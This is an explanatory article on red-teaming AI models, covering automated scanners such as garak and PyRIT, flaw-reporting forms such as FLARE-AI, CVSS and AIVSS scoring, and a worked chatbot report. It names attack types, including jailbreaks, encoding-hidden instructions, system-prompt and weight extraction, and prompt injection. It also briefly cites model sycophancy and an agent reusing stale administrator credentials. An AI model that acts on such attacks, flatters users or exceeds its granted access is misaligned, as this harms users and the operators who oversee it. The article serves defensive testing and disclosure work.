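# Red-team vulnerability reports for AI models and what automated scanner results can prove

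## Flaws, findings and how a scanner produces them

Red teaming an AI system means attacking or stress-testing it to find behaviour it should not show. The name comes from the war games of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army, which used red pieces for the enemy. American security agencies later applied the idea to computer systems. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

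Some red teamers type their attacks by hand, while others use a scanner, which is software that automatically sends a set of attack prompts to a system and scores the responses. Both methods produce findings, which are claims that a particular system has a particular flaw. A finding can be wrong, and the first step in checking it is to define "flaw".

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

The most usable definitions come from *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source form for reporting AI flaws, based on a comparison of 12 existing reporting systems and consultation with 49 experts. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

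The glossary defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference it gives is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability", which doesn't help much with a concrete case. The form is more helpful because the reporter answers two yes/no questions, whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The answers sort reports into hazards, vulnerabilities, incidents and security incidents.

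Three cases show how well this works.

**A lawyer files invented case law.** McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, cite two entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, in which lawyers submitted court briefs containing cases that a language model had made up. Nobody attacked anything, yet the lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered for it. So each is an incident, and the model's tendency to invent citations was a hazard before any lawyer relied on it. Whether it was also a flaw is harder to settle. McGregor and colleagues ask whether such harm is the expected result of a known failure rate or a sign of some deeper problem, and the answer depends on what the developer had led users to expect. (The form has a loose end here too. It asks whether someone with bad intent *could* use the flaw, and a dishonest lawyer could certainly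 use fake precedents. On a generous reading of that question, hardly any hazard would stay a hazard.)

A prompt that defeats a refusal is a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to withhold. It is a vulnerability because an attacker could use it, even though no harm has happened yet. If someone then uses the output to hurt a person, that is also an incident. These labels apply only if the developer promised a refusal. Some developers release a raw model with no protections and tell users so, and a prompt that gets offensive text from such a model doesn't break any promise.

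**A system prompt leaks.** The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator places before the user's conversation. If the operator publishes it, a leak breaks no policy. If the operator has declared it confidential, a user who can extract it has found a vulnerability. If the operator has said nothing about confidentiality, the case is harder to decide. Longpre and colleagues include a sample report that describes extracting part of a production model's weights through ordinary access and cites an "implicit expectation" that weights stay proprietary. A reporter could argue the same for a system prompt, and the operator could reply that nobody had promised secrecy. The definition of a vulnerability gives no way to decide between them.

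### Why a flaw needs a policy

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw more strictly, as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Intent is the developer's stated purpose, and scope is the range of uses and known limits. The paper contrasts this with the definition behind CVE, the long-standing public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which requires an exploitable weakness that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Unlike the CVE definition, which is the same for every product, the paper's definition depends on each product's documentation.

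The reason is that people expect machine-learning models to make mistakes. A spam filter will let some spam through, so a report of one missed email is of little use. One sample statement of intent in their paper is for a malware classifier with a false-negative rate of 0.1, meaning it misses one malicious file in ten. Under that statement, a single missed file is not a flaw, but missing three in ten in a fair sample would be, as would an easy recipe for getting a malicious file past the classifier.

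McGregor and colleagues encountered the same need in August 2024, when they took part in a DEF CON event where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before anyone could report a violation, the institute had to write new documentation that stated what the model was for. Benchmark scores could not replace this documentation, because nobody can tell from a score of 70% whether the designer considers it good enough, or for which use.

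Tying flaws to documentation makes it hard to fault a developer who promises little. Cattell and colleagues observe that Mistral published a sparse model card (the standard document describing a model's purpose and limits) for a base model meant for use inside other systems, while Meta's card for Llama 2 was extensive. The same behaviour can therefore be reportable in one model and not in the other. To address this, they include a clause that brings widespread uses into scope even if the developer never listed them. The FLARE-AI definition instead counts implicit policies. This broader definition seems better for collecting reports, but it leaves more to argue about afterwards, and a finding that rests on an implicit policy is weaker unless the reporter spells that policy out.

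### Why the target is a whole system

A finding also has to be about a specific target, which is the exact system tested: the model version, system prompt, filters, settings and route of access. The model's name alone doesn't identify all of these. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which has several families and versions, runs in different modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need such details to fix a flaw, and that most reporting systems collect only the model's name.

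The OLMo event showed what this omission can hide. OLMo ran together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful prompts and harmful responses. The judging panel knew this, but learned only while processing reports how the organisers had connected the two. When WildGuard flagged something, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than inserting a fixed refusal. OLMo could fail to follow those instructions, which made jailbreaks easier than the panel had expected. Participants could not see this setting. "OLMo with WildGuard" therefore described at least two targets built from the same models, one noticeably weaker than the other.

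The policy can also change with the target. Cattell and colleagues imagine a language model that may produce hate speech, according to its card. The model is used in a product that has a hate-speech filter and is supposed to block hate speech, according to its own card. A hateful reply is a known limitation of the model but a flaw in the product. Similarly, a security weakness in one context may not be an issue in another, according to the abstract of the garak paper, which the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* reproduces.

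Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teaming for concentrating on models and neglecting the applications, users and organisations around them. This is a fair criticism of much scanning, because a scanner can only test what it is connected to. If it is connected only to a bare model, its results don't cover the product that model is later used in.

### What happens in a scanner run

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) examined four scanners by hand and found that they share an architecture. Each scanner pairs attackers, which supply prompts, with evaluators, which check whether the prompts worked. garak, a free scanner from NVIDIA, is a convenient example because its documentation names all the parts.

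The user starts garak with the name of a target and, optionally, a list of probes. A probe is a component that produces one kind of attack prompt. For example, one family of probes hides instructions in unusual text encodings, and another requests code that would help build malware. Without a list, garak runs every probe it has. A controlling component called the harness takes the probes one at a time and sends their prompts to the target through a connector. It usually requests several responses to each prompt, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* gives ten as the default. A prompt and its responses make up an attempt.

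The responses then go to the probe's recommended detectors. A detector scores each response, and under the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation* a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a hit. At the end, garak writes a summary and detailed logs. A summary row marked 840/840, for instance, means that all 840 of the target's responses passed. At ten responses per prompt, those would come from 84 different prompts.

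A hit is a mark that software has put on a response. (garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* also uses the word for a response that really does show the failure a detector is meant to recognise.) Two dummy components that NVIDIA ships for developers show how far scan results can differ from what a target actually did. One is a fake target that answers everything with an empty string. It fails any test in which the model has to contradict a false claim, because an empty string contradicts nothing. The other is a detector that passes every response. A run with that detector alone would end as a clean scan, meaning a completed run with no hits, against any target.

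### Where the prompts and the verdicts come from

Scanners differ mainly in how they fill the two roles. The prompts may come from a fixed set, written or collected before the run, or from another language model that writes them during it. Fixed sets make it easy to put the same questions to two targets, or to one target before and after a repair, but they don't adapt to the target's responses. An attacking model can use a description of the target or try another approach after a refusal. As a result, two runs may contain different attacks. NVIDIA describes garak as a mixture of the two, although its page calls the probe in which a model writes the attacks a prototype. That probe uses a small GPT-2 model that tries to provoke toxic replies.

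Detectors divide in much the same way. Text-matching detectors look for particular words or patterns. One common version searches for refusal phrases, as does the keyword evaluator that IBM's *Evaluators Reference* describes for the company's ARES tool. Such a detector needs little computation and gives the same verdict every time, but because it checks only the wording, it can classify a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal, or a polite change of subject as compliance. A model-based detector uses a second language model to judge the response, often giving it the original prompt and a list of requirements. It can take meaning into account and explain its verdict, but it can also make mistakes. The error rates of both types should be measured on labelled data rather than guessed.

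Four tools come up constantly in this field:

- **garak** comes from NVIDIA and offers a broad library of probes, most of them based on fixed prompts. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess*, a consultancy's page, lists version 0.17.0 as a release of September 2026.
- **PyRIT**, from Microsoft, uses language models both to attack and to judge, and can keep a conversation going over several turns until the attack works or a limit ends it.
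- **Giskard**, from the company of the same name, combines fixed and model-written attacks, and tailors many of them to the user's description of what the target is for.
- **promptfoo** tests prompts, models and whole applications, and generates attacks for them. It is now part of OpenAI.

The descriptions of PyRIT and Giskard rest on the versions that Brokman and colleagues tested in the second half of 2024, when both projects were changing quickly. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reported the acquisition in March and said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use promptfoo. The tool remains open source under the MIT licence, and OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends it alongside a managed service for enterprises. OpenAI sells models and now owns a tool that many of its customers use to test models, though outsiders can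 inspect the code to see how the tool runs those tests.

### Attack success rate

The number scanners report most often is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a detector judges successful. The same data can give very different rates depending on whether the denominator is attacks or goals.

Suppose a scanner sends five prompts, collects five responses to each, and gets exactly one hit per prompt. The attack success rate is 20% if counted by response (5 out of 25) and 100% if counted by prompt, since every prompt succeeded at least once in five tries. garak's *Reporting* uses these same percentages to argue that the first figure understates the danger, since an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. garak therefore also prints hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* responses to a prompt is a hit, averaged over the prompts. For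 a prompt with *n* responses and *c* hits, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. With one hit in five responses and two tries, that gives 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

If one prompt instead draws five hits and the other four draw none, the rate by response is still 20%, but hit@5 falls from 100% to 20%. An attack success rate is therefore close to meaningless unless the report states how hits were counted.

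### Three different statements

Readers of a scanner's summary tend to confuse three statements. The first, "This flaw exists", is about one target and one policy. A hit can begin to support that statement once somebody has read the response, confirmed that it violates the policy and shown that it is more than a stray error.

"This scan found nothing" means that, in one run, the target's responses to a particular set of prompts all scored below the threshold on the detectors used. The statement can be true of a badly flawed system, since a detector that passes every response would find nothing in any system.

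"This model is safe" is a much broader claim than a clean scan can support. It covers prompts that nobody has thought of yet, policies for which the scanner has no probe, and every product that someone might build around the model. To conclude this from a clean scan, a reader has to add assumptions that the results don't supply, about the attacks the scanner never sent and the failures its detectors would have caught.

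## What a vulnerability report should contain

Before a developer can fix a flaw, somebody has to describe it well enough for a stranger to find it again. The stranger did not see the failure happen and usually has many other reports to read. Suppose that a town library with a chatbot on its website receives this message (the library, the chatbot and the message are invented):

> **Your AI is LYING to people**
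>
> I asked your chatbot about the bank holiday and it gave me false information. It does this all the time. This model is obviously unsafe and somebody is going to get hurt. I have screenshots. Other libraries probably have the same problem. Fix it before I go public.

A complaint that a library's chatbot gets things wrong "all the time" may be correct, but it doesn't let the library determine what the person asked, what the chatbot answered, when this happened, or how often.

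In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a standard AI Flaw Report that would leave fewer of these gaps. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a report that contains the system concerned, timestamps, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. Some fields are optional, and the software fills in others on submission.

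For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend "statistical validity metrics", which measure how often the bad output appears in response to relevant prompts. Reports of ordinary software bugs seldom need these metrics, because most programs respond to the same input in the same way more consistently than language models do. The recommendation doesn't specify which prompts count as relevant. A reporter could repeat one question 20 times, try 20 rewordings of it, or collect 20 questions from real users, and would probably get three different rates. Any of these rates is useful if the reporter states which method produced it.

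Many of the same people created FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form from 2026 that has more fields. Together, the two schemes cover nearly everything a recipient needs.

### Which system, and when

A report should give the model's name and version so that the developer can run the same model. It should also state the mode, because many models can answer either at once or after a long stretch of reasoning, and a failure may appear in only one of the two. The developer can work out from the access route which system prompt and filters stood between the user and the model. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are, also help the developer reproduce the failure. The reporter's country matters more for legal reasons than for reproducing the failure. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues to include it, partly because the developers have duties under the EU's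 Digital Services Act.

An ordinary user can't see most of this, so the FLARE-AI form has an "unknown" option to discourage guessing. A wrong version number can be worse than none, because the developer may test the wrong model, see no failure and close the report.

A report should give the exact time of the test, including the time zone, and ideally a session identifier, so that the developer can look up which version was running and retrieve the logs. Developers can change a hosted model without users noticing, and after a repair outsiders may be unable to reproduce the failure.

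Both fields are easy to get wrong, even for experts. The FLARE-AI paper includes a sample report about extracting part of a model's weights. The report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected version, but its description says the reporter extracted the weights from two other models, ada and babbage. Its only date, 18 September 2025, is the day someone created the record, although researchers had published an attack of this kind in 2024. If the report were real, an engineer at OpenAI would first have to find out which of the three models to examine and the date of the version that was attacked.

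### What the system should have done

The recipient uses the policy field to decide whether the report describes a flaw and which team should handle it. The best entry quotes the promise the system broke and gives the date the reporter read it, since companies revise their pages. Suppose the library's help page says that the chatbot takes opening hours from the official timetable and refers people to staff if it can't find the hours. If the chatbot then gives the wrong hours, it has broken a written promise, and the library doesn't have to debate whether such mistakes are acceptable.

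FLARE-AI displays links to the relevant terms of use once a reporter has chosen a product. Its designers renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations" because the first label seemed to imply that the reporter was admitting wrongdoing. Academics they consulted also suggested a field for the expected behaviour, next to the observed behaviour. If no document covers the case, the expected behaviour may be the most useful line in the report, because it gives the recipient a definite claim to accept or dispute.

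### Showing that the failure happens

A vulnerability report should give the exact steps that produced the failure, so the recipient can reproduce it and later repeat the steps to check whether a repair worked. The steps should include the exact wording of the prompt, since paraphrasing it can make the failure disappear. They should also include any uploaded file and say whether the conversation was new, because earlier messages influence later replies.

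Full transcripts let the recipient check the reporter's judgement. The library's correspondent wrote "false information", which could mean wrong hours, a wrong reason for the closure, or a sensible answer to a badly phrased question. The transcripts should include the tries in which the system behaved well, because nobody can check the failure rate without them. A screenshot is a poor substitute because it often cuts off the beginning of the conversation. Security researchers also asked for a description field beside each uploaded file, so that the recipient knows what each one is for.

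A recipient can use the failure rate to decide how many times to try reproducing the flaw. If a model fails in one try out of ten, a developer who makes five tries has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing nothing wrong, and may well reject a correct report. If it fails in 13 tries out of 20, the chance of five good answers in a row is about 0.5%. How many tries the reporter should make depends on what the report claims, but even a count from a few tries is better than an adjective. FLARE-AI's sample gives the prevalence of its flaw as "uncommon", and the form treats statistical metrics as optional, which is a step back from the 2025 recommendation.

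### Who is affected, and what else might be

A statement of impact helps the recipient prioritize reports and send each to the right team, such as privacy or safeguards. It should separate effects on people from effects on the system, and say who is affected. Longpre and colleagues combined fixed choices with free text in their reporting form after researchers complained that choices such as "vulnerable populations" and "administrators" were too vague to use. They also moved the impact categories ahead of the detailed description so that the categories can guide what the reporter writes.

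The next field lists other systems that may have the same flaw. Many flaws are "transferable": an attack that works on one model tends to work on similar ones. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute says that someone who finds a problem in one system isn't checking all the other vendors for it. If the report lists likely candidates, the recipient can warn those responsible for them. The reporter should separate systems they tested from systems they only suspect. Instead of guessing that other libraries probably have the same problem, the reporter could try the attack ten times on a neighbouring library's chatbot, which would provide evidence and could help to locate the fault.

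### Disclosure plans and contact details

If the reporter has already posted a jailbreak publicly, attackers may be using it, and the developer should deal with it sooner than a private one. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that knowing about prior or imminent publication was critical for setting priorities, but only two of the 12 existing forms the researchers studied have a field for it. The coordinating bodies also wanted a field for whether the reporter had already told other companies or agencies, to avoid duplicate work.

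How much warning a developer should get depends on the flaw. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A flaw counts as a security vulnerability if it is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, likely to give malicious people real help in the near term, and open to a specific technical fix. Universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, are one example. Developers get advance notice of security vulnerabilities, much as they would for ordinary software. Transluce expects to classify most of the problems it finds in model behaviour as behavioural flaws.

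Contact details let the recipient ask questions and agree on a publication date. They may also expose the reporter to retaliation, and only three of the 12 forms allow anonymity. In FLARE-AI, contact information is optional but encouraged. The paper is a little inconsistent, since it also lists a "reporter identifier" as a required field.

### What existing forms collect

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 prominent reporting schemes from AI developers, incident databases and security bodies. They recorded each scheme's general rules, such as what it accepts and whether it publishes reports, and checked which of about 30 kinds of information it explicitly requested. They looked up the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since. The OECD's scheme is a framework that some governments use internally, and the public can't yet submit reports through it.

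| Scheme | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security reports through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Google, AI vulnerability rewards | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| OpenAI, content reports | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
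| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS, on attacks against AI | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The forms run from 7 fields to 53, but the number of fields is a weak guide to what a recipient learns. OpenAI's seven-field form covers 11 kinds of information, while the AI Incident Database covers nine with 19 fields. FLARE-AI covers more than MITRE ATLAS with at most 30 fields against 53. (Its designers wrote both the form and the list of things to count, so its first place in the last column isn't surprising.)

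Most of the forms collect little about the target beyond the model's name, and they categorize problems differently. Google distinguishes four categories of prompt attack, accepts only three of them in its rewards programme, and sends reports about harmful content elsewhere.

### Short forms or long ones

The security researchers and red teamers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that too many required fields would lead to fewer reports. Many of them report flaws in their own time. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies may have to fill in a different form for each. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

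Recipients want more detail and have reason to fear getting too many thin reports. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, Apple limited how many bug reports a researcher could submit, with a 30-day waiting period, because low-quality AI-generated reports were clogging its review process. The limit then blocked Bynario, an Italian startup, from reporting a vulnerability that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Those reports concerned ordinary software, but the problem is at least as serious for AI developers, since anyone can produce endless slight variations on one jailbreak. Researchers suggested that FLARE-AI detect duplicates by comparing meanings, because a search for identical text would miss reworded ones.

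The proposed solution is to make the report's questions depend on the case. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues had already noted that the relevant information depends on whether the flaw has caused harm and whether a malicious actor is involved. FLARE-AI opens with yes/no questions about both points and about whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic.

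The reporter's answers about harm and intent determine which fields appear next. For example, someone reporting that a chatbot gave the wrong opening hours isn't shown the questions about an attacker's resources and objectives. Six fields are required: the reporter identifier, the system, the classification of the flaw, a description, the impact categories and a timestamp. A report can have up to 30 fields, including the optional ones.

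This removes questions that don't apply, but it doesn't shorten the laborious ones that do. Steps to reproduce, evidence and failure rates are all optional, so the library's angry correspondent could complete all six required fields and still tell the library almost nothing. Requiring only a few fields makes people more likely to submit a report, but its quality then depends on whether they fill in the optional ones. Longpre and colleagues had red teamers report real flaws using early versions of the form, and fixed the parts where the red teamers got stuck. They left measuring whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs to future work, and it has not yet been measured.

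The finished report is a file in JSON, a plain-text format that labels each piece of information, or in JSON-LD, which adds links that specify what the labels refer to. In the sample, for example, one label holds the model's name and version and a link to the developer's page about that model. Two databases can then match their reports on the same system, even if they list it under different names. The file also contains the original answers in ordinary JSON, for recipients whose software can't read the links.

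Because the file names the affected system in a standard way, software can choose the recipients. The paper describes automatic delivery to developers, security agencies and incident databases from a single submission. At the launch on 1 July 2026, routing was only partly active. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the demo delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For everyone else, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. Experts cited in El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* cautioned that the platform would have to filter out irrelevant reports and get backing from bodies with the authority to validate cases. It may also have to coexist with rivals. Antipov (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* that the Linux Foundation presented its own scheme for sharing AI incidents five weeks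 after the launch.

### What CVSS measures

Software companies usually rank vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores them from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security-incident teams, maintains the system.

Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the ratings that make up the base score in CVSS 4.0, the current version. Five describe how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, whether it needs special conditions, what privileges the attacker must have, and whether a victim has to do anything. The other six describe the damage. The assessor rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for any systems beyond it.

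Even for ordinary software, people tend to read too much into a CVSS score. The US government's National Vulnerability Database says on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". Its staff rate only the base metrics, which leave out the current threat and each organisation's circumstances. They assume the worst about any details a vendor withholds, so a vulnerability announced with no details gets a 10.0. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) reports that FIRST introduced separate labels, such as CVSS-B for a base score alone and CVSS-BT for one that includes the threat, to remind people that the base score isn't the whole system.

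Model behaviour fits this scale badly. If a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine, no data leaks, nobody alters a file, and the service stays up. The assessor therefore rates all six kinds of damage as "none", and the score is 0. Counting the bad advice as a loss of integrity would mean counting every wrong answer from any chatbot as one too. Version 4.0 added a Safety metric after critics said that the previous version neglected human safety. However, the metric belongs to a supplemental group that provides context, and none of FIRST's score labels includes that group.

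CVSS also doesn't record how often an attack works. Its attack complexity rating can only be low or high, which doesn't distinguish a jailbreak that works every time from one that works once in 50 tries. Scale is another difficulty. Academics told Longpre and colleagues that sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, might look minor in any one conversation and still be severe across millions. FLARE-AI therefore rates severity to an individual and severity to society separately. Reporters set these ratings by their own judgement, without a formula, but the ratings at least address the relevant harms.

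### Scores made for AI agents

OWASP, a security community known for its lists of common software risks, is developing a scoring system for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email or databases. Version 0.8 of this system, AIVSS, dates from March 2026. It starts from the CVSS base score and adds a share of the remaining distance to 10:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

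*B* is the base score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each of which the assessor rates 0, 0.5 or 1: how far the agent acts without human approval, the power of its tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, interaction with other agents, and ability to modify itself. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 by default or if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* ranges from 1 for weak or no mitigations to 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

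In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and later uses them without further checks. The base score is 8.7 and the factors add up to 8. The formula adds 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.0, for a final score of 9.7.

Unlike CVSS, this reflects that the same software weakness is worse in an agent that can act on it unsupervised. It also changes the recommended fix. OWASP mentions a flaw whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1 (the factors would have to add up to about 6.5). In such cases, OWASP advises limiting the agent's freedom, because patching the small technical weakness would barely reduce the risk.

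The arithmetic can produce odd scores. With the factor ratings from the credentials example, a flaw with a base score of 0 would still get 7.8, which is high. Every flaw in such an agent would score between 7.8 and 10, unless the assessor rated the factors differently for each. Strong mitigations multiply the score by 0.67, so even a 10 would become 6.7, or medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional.

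AIVSS doesn't solve the scoring problem for the health chatbot either. If the chatbot's factors added up to 2, it would score 1.9 whether it recommended a dangerous dose or got a cinema's programme wrong. The formula adds risk for what an agent can do, but still takes the harm itself from CVSS. OWASP cautions assessors to compare severity bands rather than decimals and never to average scores, because the difference between 5 and 6 doesn't mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10. It is also working on a complementary method that uses decision trees.

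For now, a CVSS score makes sense when an attacker gains access, alters data or takes a service down, and AIVSS can supplement it if the target is an agent. For other failures, a sentence on who could be harmed and how, along with the failure rate, is more informative than either score.

### Where reports go: CVE, CWE and AVID

A CVE record identifies one vulnerability by a number that everyone can use to refer to it. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, classifies the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. CWE-20, for example, covers software that fails to check its input properly. AVID collects AI failures and sorts them under security, ethics and performance.

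FLARE-AI's designers built conversions for all three. For CVE, the form supplies the type of vulnerability, the attack route, the privileges and user actions the attack needs, and the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Longpre and colleagues put prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read), model extraction and data poisoning in the CVE group. For AVID, the form supplies the harm categories, severity, prevalence and reproducibility. Software can also fill AVID records from scanner logs.

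The CWE field is harder to fill in because it concerns causes. An outsider can see that a chatbot gave a wrong answer, but not whether the training data, the system prompt or something else caused it. Researchers raised this problem during the consultations and suggested making such fields optional, with the reporter giving a best guess.

A correctly formatted file doesn't guarantee a record. CVE covers only damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the dangerous dose would not qualify, though it could go to AVID and the developer. Reports also go through human review. One of FLARE-AI's working connections is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs among vendors. CERT/CC's staff review each report that arrives there. If a report warrants it, they contact the affected companies and can issue a CVE number.

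### Material that must never be attached

The advice to keep full transcripts and repeat the test never applies to child sexual abuse material. In many places, possessing such material is a strict-liability offence, which means a prosecutor need not prove bad intent. This can apply to synthetic images as well as real ones. A reporter who attaches such an image as evidence may commit an offence and put illegal material in the hands of everyone who receives the report. Trying to reproduce the failure could create more of it.

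Of the 12 schemes in the survey, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this in its form. FLARE-AI deals with it in the first step, where a "yes" to the third opening question stops the normal submission and shows the reporter how to contact the proper authorities, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. In an early version, guidance appeared only if the reporter chose the category "sexualization". Child-safety experts pointed out that people might file the same problem under harms to children or human rights, so the designers made the guidance appear for those categories too.

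The experts also proposed a two-track system in which the authorities would get the details and the developer would get a sanitised report. Some wanted the developer's report to have no free-text box, since even a written description could count as distribution. It would record only that a risk existed and which model was affected.

### The library report, corrected

Here is how the correspondent could have reported the library's chatbot. All names and results are invented.

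| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Chatbot gives normal opening hours for a bank holiday on which the library is closed |
| Classification | Known harm so far: none. Useful to someone with bad intent: no. Child sexual abuse material: no. Type: hazard |
| Target | Chat assistant on the "Ask us" page of the Fernhill Town Library website. The page names the model as Larch 2; exact version unknown. Only one mode available. Used without logging in, from England. Users can't see or change any settings |
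| Time of test | Tuesday 18 August 2026, 14:05 to 14:50, British Summer Time |
| Documented claim | Help page, read the same day: "Opening hours come from our official timetable. If the assistant can't find them, it will refer you to staff." The timetable lists Monday 31 August as closed |
| Expected behaviour | The assistant states that the library is closed, or refers the user to staff |
| Observed behaviour | The assistant states that the library is open from 9 to 5 |
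| Steps to reproduce | Start a new conversation. Enter exactly: "Is the library open on Monday 31 August?" Compare the answer with the timetable |
| Frequency | Same wording in 20 new conversations: 13 wrong, 5 correct, 2 referrals to staff. Same question about Monday 24 August, an ordinary working day, in 20 new conversations: all correct |
| Evidence | One text file with all 40 conversations in order, including the correct ones, with times and conversation numbers. One screenshot of the timetable |
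| Impact | Visitors may make a wasted journey, which matters most to people who travel far or find travel difficult. Severity for an individual: low. For society: low. No CVSS score, because there is no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| Other systems | Oakbridge Library's assistant, which names the same model, gave no wrong answers about the same holiday in 10 new conversations (second text file). No others tested |
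| Disclosure | Not published or reported elsewhere. The reporter will post a warning on the town's online forum on 28 August if the answers are still wrong |
| Contact | Name and email address supplied. The library may pass them on to its software supplier |

A member of the library's staff can now check the main claim in a few minutes and knows the date by which it matters. The comparison with an ordinary Monday suggests that the chatbot can read the regular timetable but often misses the exceptions. The result from Oakbridge suggests that the fault is more likely to be in how Fernhill's supplier connected the model to the timetable than in the model itself. Ten conversations with a differently configured chatbot can't confirm that, so the reporter gives the result and leaves the diagnosis to the supplier. The reporter has also removed the claims that the model is "obviously unsafe" and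 that somebody will get hurt, because nothing in the 50 conversations supports them.

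## How much evidence a reported finding needs

In the corrected library report, the chatbot gave the wrong hours in 13 of 20 conversations. This is good evidence that it mishandles one question about one date, but weak evidence that it gets bank holidays wrong in general, because the reporter asked about only one of them.

### From one bad output to a systematic flaw

A single bad output shows that the target can produce it. The reporter needs an authentic, complete record of the conversation, but that record doesn't show how often the failure happens.

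To show that a failure is reproducible, the reporter sends exactly the same prompt to the same target in new conversations and counts the good answers as well as the bad ones. Even a failure that occurs in one try out of ten counts as reproducible, as long as the report gives the rate.

A systematic flaw affects a whole kind of prompt or use. The reporter has to define that kind, choose varied examples without first checking which ones fail, and compare the failure rate with what the documentation promises. For the library, the reporter could ask about every bank holiday of the year in several wordings, and about ordinary days for comparison.

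The right repair depends on whether the chatbot is wrong only about 31 August or can't read exceptions to the timetable at all. The library's supplier could add "closed on 31 August" to the system prompt, and the chatbot would then answer the reported question correctly every time. But if it can't read exceptions, it will still give the wrong opening hours for Christmas.

### Generative Red Team 2

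Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2), a DEF CON event on OLMo in August 2024, was an early test of how to judge such claims. Shayne Longpre and Avijit Ghosh, who co-wrote the paper about it, later worked on the reporting formats described above.

The organisers opened by telling the audience that they would find no flaws, which was a joke because the organisers had deliberately put unachievable claims into the model's documentation. Over two days, the 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

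Participants got little guidance beyond a three-part rubric. A report had to show that the problem mattered (significance), that the data supported the claim (evidence) and that the behaviour violated the documentation (confusingly named "consistency").

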